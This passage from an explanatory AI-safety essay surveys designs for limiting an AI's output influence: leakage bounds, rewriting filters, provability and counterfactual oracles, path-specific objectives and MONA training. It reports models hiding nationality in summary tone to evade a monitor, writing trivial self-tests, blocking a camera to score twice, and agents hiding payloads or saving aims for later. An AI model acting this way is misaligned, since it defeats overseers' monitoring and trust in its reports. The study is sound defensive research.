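D can also account for all of the leakage. Suppose a safe's code is a single digit. An agent gives a random digit in one report, then adds the code to that digit and gives the last digit of the sum in the next report. Neither report alone contains any information about the code, so ε is 0. But subtracting the first digit from the second, and adding 10 if the result is negative, gives the code, so together the reports leak 3.3 bits.

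To keep ε low, Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that gives the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something harmless, such as a blank answer. Suppose the worst answer would leak 1.66 bits and the operators want to allow no more than 0.5 bits over 20 independent answers. Then ε is 0.5/20, or 0.025, and t is 0.025/1.66, or about 1.5%. An honest user would get a real answer about once in 66 questions. Still, if all 20 answers were as bad as the worst one, there would be a 26% chance that at least one got through, because the bound limits only the average leakage.

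Glukhov and colleagues proved that any mechanism with such a guarantee also limits what an honest user can learn, especially if the useful knowledge is close to the dangerous knowledge.

In their setting, the person asking is the attacker and the answering model is honest. With an exempted output, the agent itself might spread something harmful over several answers. One report could recommend fixing the bridge's cable to the girders, a second could specify a weld for all fixings, and a third could advise the council to inspect only the road surface. A filter would have to check all three together to detect the danger. Checking one message at a time would also miss the reliance that harmless-looking messages can build. The agent also controls how its answers depend on one another, so the operators cannot assume that D is 0.

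### What rewriting removes

A rewriting filter can destroy a payload without finding it. The simplest example is rounding each coordinate to the four digits the laser needs, which removes all 26.6 bits of spare capacity in the extra digits. The remaining digits may still have some spare capacity. If the laser would still hit the asteroid with the fourth digit one too high or one too low, each coordinate has three acceptable values, so the pair has nine combinations and can carry about 3.2 bits.

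For text, the operators can require a fixed format. Most of the 78 bits of spare capacity in the one-page bridge summary came from the wording and order of the findings. A program could print the chosen findings in the consultant's words and original order, which would leave only the 8.6 bits in the choice of findings. But the agent could still choose among almost 400 acceptable selections, and omitting findings is also its best way to slant the summary.

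If a fixed format is too rigid, a second language model can paraphrase the agent's text. This destroys a payload that depends on exact wording, but a payload in the meaning survives because the second model has to preserve the meaning. For example, the agent could send one bit by choosing whether to mention the ferry. The second model must also be trustworthy, because it chooses the words and could add its own payload.

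Ball and colleagues proved a related result about filters that rewrite prompts. If a hidden mark survives every edit the filter may make, the filter has to either reject the prompt or let it take effect. The same reasoning should apply to outputs. Whether such a mark exists depends on how freely the filter can edit, and nobody has yet built one that provably survives every rewording that preserves the meaning.

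*StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) found that rewriting every output protects far better against hidden messages than rewriting only the outputs a detector flags.

Rewriting is much less effective against persuasion and instructions. A filter could tone down emotional language, or state every risk as both a chance of success and a chance of failure. But it could not restore an omitted finding without checking the consultant's report. Rewriting that leaves the bridge design intact also leaves the weld in it.

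### An oracle that only reports whether a theorem was proved

A formal checker does not have to judge slant or intent, but it tests only what the specification covers. It could confirm that the bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry, but it would pass the weld unless someone had added a requirement about cracking over 25 years.

For a mathematical theorem, the specification can be complete. Alignment researchers have a thought experiment based on this, called the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. It is named after the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough to derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance, and an AI looks for a proof from these axioms. The proof goes only to a checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the checker, so nobody reads the proof.

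This design closes off almost all the ways an output can have influence. A single bit can't hold an argument or a plan, and the AI can't freely choose its value. The agent in the currency example could name either policy, but this AI can't get a 1 for a statement that has no proof. It can only withhold a proof it has found. It could still send information through a pattern of failures over many theorems, and a flaw in the checker could let a false proof through.

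The usual objection is that the oracle would be safe and could speed up mathematics a great deal, but would do little to protect anyone from other, more dangerous AI systems. People working on that problem seldom know which theorem they need, because most of the work is finding the right thing to prove. If the AI could suggest theorems, or outline a safer kind of AI and prove something about it, its output would again be rich enough to influence the design.

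In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities built something close to the checking half of this design. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities certified it within a day, using several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they also confirmed that the proved statement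 matches the real hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions.

People can now rely on a theorem from an AI without trusting the AI or reading its proof, even for one of the most famous problems in mathematics. This makes the oracle much more powerful than it seemed as a thought experiment, but it doesn't answer the objection about protection. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that the result surprised no mathematicians, who had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true. They now expect to spend months studying the proof for new ideas. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The oracle would have destroyed that proof after confirming what mathematicians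 already expected.

Releasing the proof restores the spare capacity for hidden messages. If one line in 100 could take either of two equally valid forms, a proof of 17 million lines could hold 170,000 bits of hidden data. The checkers would accept every version because they test only whether a proof is valid. Developers might also train later models on the proof, including any data hidden in it.

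The oracle may be more useful for checking software. Engineers could write the laser's control program themselves and ask the oracle whether the program rejects every badly formed coordinate. Here they know which theorem they want proved. An answer of 1 would protect them from a payload that relied on the program accepting badly formed coordinates, and they wouldn't have to read anything the AI wrote. It would not protect them from valid coordinates that aim the laser at the wrong target.

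## Changing what the agent gains from its output

Size limits and filters restrict what an agent can send, but they don't remove whatever reasons it had to misuse the channel. Other designs leave the channel open and change the agent's goal so that it gains nothing by influencing its readers. This is easy in the laser example, because an agent that scores 1 for correct coordinates gains nothing by adding an alarming note. It is harder when the answer itself affects what happens next.

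### Predictions that come true because people read them

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an AI system that predicts share prices. If the system predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week, and investors trust it, the company may quickly go bankrupt. The prediction would then be accurate, and the system would get its full reward.

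A reward for accuracy can favour predictions that help make themselves true. Suppose the town council asks an agent how many people will take the ferry next year. If the agent says 50,000, the ferry company keeps its timetable and about 50,000 people travel. If it says 10,000, the company cuts most of its sailings and about 10,000 people travel. If passenger numbers are easier to predict under the reduced timetable, the agent scores better by saying 10,000.

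Most question-answering systems don't have this incentive, because their developers train them on examples whose correct answers already exist. The incentive appears when the feedback depends on what happens after people act on the answer.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose an oracle that answers as if nobody would ever read its answer. It works in four steps.

1. People ask about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit. The oracle writes its answer, o.
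2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. Call the erasure E, and suppose it has a 1% chance.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits until it can measure F, compares it with o and gives the oracle a reward of S(F, o).

The whole reward is

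R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. The oracle has to write its answer before the device decides. A message that would talk readers into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because the reward is already 0 by the time they read it. The answer affects the reward only when it has no readers.

The oracle also needs a reason to be honest, which comes from the choice of S. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives the highest expected score for reporting one's true expectation. A common one is −(F − o)². Suppose a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. An answer of 6 is wrong by 2 either way and scores −4. An answer of 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, for an average of −8. In general, the expected score is

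−(variance of F) − (mean of F − o)².

The oracle can change only the second term, which is highest when o equals the mean of F given an erasure. The 1% chance of erasure scales every answer's expected score by the same factor, so it doesn't change which answer is best.

The oracle can answer many questions at once if their scores are added together. It can also name the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability. Under one suitable scoring rule, naming an outcome with probability p and reporting p honestly has an expected score of p². If three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the most likely one.

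### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If a prediction became public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the public prediction was 6.

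The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them. Its error fell to zero on those predictions but not on published ones. By the formula, even a perfectly trained network's published predictions are wrong by 30% of the profit each company would make without publication. For example, it predicts 25 for the most profitable company, which makes 32.5 once the prediction is published.

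A network that learned from published predictions could have removed that error by predicting 10.5 for the company that would have made 6, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 is 10.5. It would have made its predictions perfect by raising the company's profit by 75%.

The counterfactual oracle has no reason to steer the real world, but its predictions about that world are less accurate. For warnings, this matters little. If the oracle predicts flood damage to the bridge and the council then reinforces the bridge, the prediction turns out wrong but was still useful to the council. However, honest predictions still have influence. The published prediction of 6 changed the company's profit, even though the network gained nothing from the change.

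### Limits of the counterfactual oracle

The automated system must be able to score the answer without anyone reading it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. A bridge design would be much harder to score, because somebody would have to build the bridge from drawings that nobody had read, then wait 25 years. A one-page summary has no later measurement to compare it with. This approach therefore suits forecasts much better than the plans and prose that make an exempted output most useful.

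After an erasure, people also have to go without the answer. If they always put the same question to a second, identical oracle, the first oracle can anticipate this, so it expects the public to read a prediction after all. If every oracle expects the next one's answer to be published, the only consistent prediction for the company that would have made 6 is 10.5, the self-fulfilling one.

Feedback is slow too. With a 1% chance of erasure, it takes about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. The oracle must also be unable to influence the random device that triggers erasures, because under the rule −(F − o)² an erasure can only lower its reward. An oracle that could tamper with the device would prevent erasures.

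If all this holds, the oracle has no motive to persuade its readers, give them harmful instructions or send a hidden payload to someone outside. It could still gain from a payload aimed at the scoring program. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that nobody can manipulate that program, which is more plausible if it accepts only a number in a fixed format.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes agents that work out which action would be best in a deliberately altered model of the world, then perform that action in the real one. One of its examples is a counterfactual oracle. The approach requires designers to control which model the agent plans with, and they may not be able to do that if its planning emerges from training.

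### Splitting a task between two agents

Armstrong and Levinstein's two-agent version of the laser task also relies on an imagined world. Each agent, Alice or Bob, plans as if the other were off, however unlikely that is, because it is nearly indifferent to what happens if the other is on.

Suppose a random four-digit number replaces Bob's coordinate when Bob is off. Alice's correct coordinate then raises the chance of a hit from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, so Alice's R is about 0.0001. If a correct coordinate is worth 1 to Alice, Alice will supply one for any μ up to nearly 10,000. A single agent without an exemption would supply both coordinates only if μ were below about 1. Splitting the coordinates between two agents therefore lets people use a far stricter penalty and still deflect the asteroid.

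Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this fails if the agents are robots that can see each other. Alice would then have to act as if Bob were off while watching Bob work, and its behavior would probably become undefined.

A more serious objection is that Alice could build something that is harmless only while Bob is off, such as a machine that supplies the correct coordinate if Bob is off and does something dangerous if Bob is on. Alice gains nothing from the danger, but has no reason to avoid it, because its penalty covers only the case where Bob is off, and Bob is actually on. Armstrong and Levinstein meet the same problem when they try to extend the method to agents that move around. A rule under which nothing happens if the other agent is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on, counts as low-impact because the penalty covers only the first case. They found no easy way to exclude such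 artificial rules.

One possible fix is to require that even a very intelligent observer could not deduce from Alice's output that Bob's state mattered to it. Designers would then need a way to measure what such an observer could deduce. The requirement matters more for a long set of instructions, which has plenty of room for a conditional plan, than for a four-digit coordinate, which has little.

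The split also doesn't prevent harm that requires the finished product. Suppose Alice designs the bridge's girders and Bob designs its foundations. If Bob is off, the town has no bridge, so a bad weld on Alice's girders can't cause a collapse and adds nothing to her penalty. Persuasion is hard to split, because half a slanted summary can still change a vote.

### Penalizing the output's effect on readers

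A designer could also give up the exemption and penalize the output more selectively. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) does this for systems that choose what to show people online. Before deployment, the method estimates how a recommender would change its users' preferences, then penalizes it for changes that go beyond a set of "safe shifts". In simulations, recommenders with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than those without it. The method needs a model of how users make choices. Because preferences can't be observed directly, designers can only check whether that model predicts what users do.

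For a written answer, the baseline determines how much usefulness is lost to the penalty. Suppose the councillors think there is a 60% chance that the town can afford the bridge, and the consultant's report shows that it almost certainly can't. An honest summary lowers their estimate to 10%, while a vague one leaves it at 60%. If the penalty is the change in belief, the honest summary incurs a penalty of 0.50 and the vague one incurs none, so a heavy penalty produces an agent that tells people what they already think.

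A better baseline is what the councillors would believe after reading the whole report. If that is 12%, the penalty is only 0.02 for the honest summary and 0.48 for the vague one. But someone then has to predict how 20 findings would affect nine particular people, and an agent that can do that also knows a lot about how to persuade them.

This penalty targets persuasion, so it would miss the bad weld, which changes nobody's opinion, and extra digits that trigger a flaw in the laser's software.

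### Imitating a human author

Armstrong and Levinstein consider putting another author in the box, such as a person, a simpler AI or a chatbot, to write the message if the agent stays off. The penalty can then include the output, because a sensible letter arrives either way. If a person's letter would give the bridge a probability of 0.60 and the agent's letter gives it 0.90, the agent's penalty is 0.30. The agent can reduce this to 0 by writing what the person would have written. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that the penalty now motivates a perfect imitation of the other author "and nothing more".

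Such an agent could save a lot of work, but it couldn't aim the laser, because the operators have no author who can calculate the coordinates. It would also reproduce its author's slant and mistakes, including any bad welds. Armstrong and Levinstein recover some usefulness by conditioning on an announced success. Another compromise is to use the limits on selection described earlier, which let the agent send a message up to k times as often as the ordinary author would, with k = 1 being perfect imitation.

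Imitation limits persuasion and instructions to roughly what the human author would have achieved. It doesn't stop a hidden payload if the designer compares only the text, because the agent can use each wording exactly as often as a person would while letting a secret key determine when. Cachin's perfectly secure systems hide messages this way. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty compares whole worlds, so it would also count what the receiver does with the payload, provided that the agent foresees it and the variables chosen for the comparison capture it.

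### Removing the incentive to influence one thing

A designer can make influence on readers worthless to the agent instead of penalizing it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) analyses an algorithm that selects social media posts to maximize clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect what users click on, so the algorithm may gain by changing those opinions. For instance, it may make users more emotional if that makes their clicks easier to predict.

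Carey and colleagues prove that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of causes runs from the agent's decision through that variable to its reward. Designers of an algorithm that recommends posts can remove its incentive to change users' opinions by rewarding it for the clicks that users would make with their original opinions. The posts would still affect opinions, but the changed opinions would no longer affect the reward. The click predictor must leave out the effects of changed opinions, or the incentive returns. Another variable that closely tracks opinions could also bring it back.

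Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this to agents that make a series of decisions. Their method protects what they call "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately, such as a person's political beliefs. If Z is the delicate part, the agent's score for action a is

U(a, Z₀),

where Z₀ is the value Z would have had if the agent had taken a default action instead. The agent gets credit for everything a achieves except through its effect on Z.

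They illustrate this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. With the person's position as Z, the robot calculates its score as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short path.

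The same method would remove the laser agent's motive for sending its alarming note, which helped only by getting the operators to hand over the firing controls. If Z is defined as who holds the controls, the agent's coordinates get the same score whether or not it sends the note. The agent would then be indifferent to sending the note, but would still have no reason to withhold it.

Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the agent's incentive to change Z does not keep Z unchanged. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever a recommender showed them. The path-specific objective slowed this drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some. The method is therefore safe only if Z is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing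 it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove, and that experiments generally can't measure path-specific effects over several steps, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

The choice of Z also limits what the agent is good for. A summary is useful because it changes what councillors believe. If Z includes all their beliefs about the bridge, a clear summary and gibberish get the same score. Designers would have to include only some beliefs in Z, such as how far the councillors trust the agent. For instructions, they would have to leave out of Z the actions that readers are supposed to carry out, so the objective would do little to prevent a harmful plan. The objective would remove the motive for a hidden payload only if Z included whatever the payload was meant to change.

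### Training with a short horizon

The most direct tests with trained language models concern agents that gain nothing from later steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, start from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to maximise its total reward over a whole series of steps. It can learn to take an early step only because that step makes a later reward easier to get. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, rewards each step separately with

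r + A.

Here r is the immediate reward, and A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer understands well enough to approve.

One of Farquhar and colleagues' tests involves a hidden payload. Gemini 1.5 Flash first has to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from its own summary whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. They built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average score without nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

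With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 while almost never setting off the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, as in the loan test described earlier, and to read that tone in the second step. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. With MONA, the model no longer gained anything in the summary step from making a better decision later. It scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities made little difference.

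The signal also became more private during ordinary training. An untrained copy of the model could make good use of the summaries at first, but it later did worse with them while the trained model did better.

In another experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward in the second step depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary training produced models that wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, one model tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on proper tests that the researchers had held back.

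The overseer has to judge the plan, not its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a fixed copy of the model's decisions from each summary, the model again learned to signal nationality through tone. For an exempted output, developers would have to reward an answer for how good it looks to a careful overseer, and never for what happened after people used it. As a result, the model can't learn excellent strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with a suitable approval signal, MONA does at least as well as imitating an expert, but they expect ordinary training to achieve more reward than either. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

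In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined the approval signal in a third environment from the original study. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by first blocking a camera with a box. Heath compared the original study's released results with new runs in which simple trained classifiers supplied the approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
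|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Learned approval looks safe but nearly useless, though the evidence for both is limited. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The zero in the last row is also weak evidence of safety because an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat.

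### What a short horizon leaves open

Short-horizon training removes the reward for strategies that need several messages. An agent would have no reason to split a harmful design across three reports, steer people towards easier questions or earn trust now to use it later. In Oberman's model of reliance, short-horizon training corresponds to a discount factor γ of 0, which is below the threshold for building reliance whenever a reliance-building message reduces the approval the adviser gets immediately.

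MONA doesn't help if one message is enough to exert the influence. Farquhar and colleagues say that it can't fix flattery within a single answer, and that the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever supplies the approval. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for people's well-being, describes how this happens in practice. Developers often ask people, within a single session, which of two responses is better. Those judgments favour responses that agree with users and accept their view of the situation, even if the users are worse off later. A short horizon makes the model depend more on such judgments. A slanted summary, a bridge design with a bad weld or a payload in one set of coordinates could all earn approval in a single step.

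### If training produces a different goal

Unlike a limit of ten bits, which holds whatever the agent wants, the designs in this section depend on the agent wanting what its designers specified, and developers don't write a goal directly into a trained model. Everitt and colleagues note that a model with fixed weights receives no reward once people start using it. They assume that it will still act as if it were maximising its training reward, which is often a useful way to predict behavior but isn't guaranteed to be right. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about MONA, which removes the incentive that training would otherwise create for plans over many steps. A model that picked up other aims elsewhere could still pursue such a plan.

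The counterfactual oracle would keep a partial safeguard. It can't tell in advance which answers the device will erase, so every erasure is a surprise inspection. But with a 1% chance of erasure, a misleading answer has a 99% chance of reaching its readers, and an inspection may reveal only a forecasting error that an honest oracle could also make. Shutting the oracle down before people read its answer doesn't help if it cares about what happens after the shutdown.

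The two-agent split would lose its protection if Alice and Bob cared about the world in which both are switched on, because each could then choose its half of the output to work with the other's. A path-specific objective, or a penalty that the agent calculates for itself, would not constrain an agent that had learned to pursue something else. A separate program that blocked messages that departed too far from human writing would not depend on the agent's goal, but it could still miss some harmful messages.

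Short-horizon training can correct some bad habits if they appear during training. In the camera environment, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera, then used MONA to train it to do the task properly. Training could correct this agent because it cheated openly in every run. The overseer would have nothing to penalize in a model that sent only approved answers during training and saved its other aims for later.
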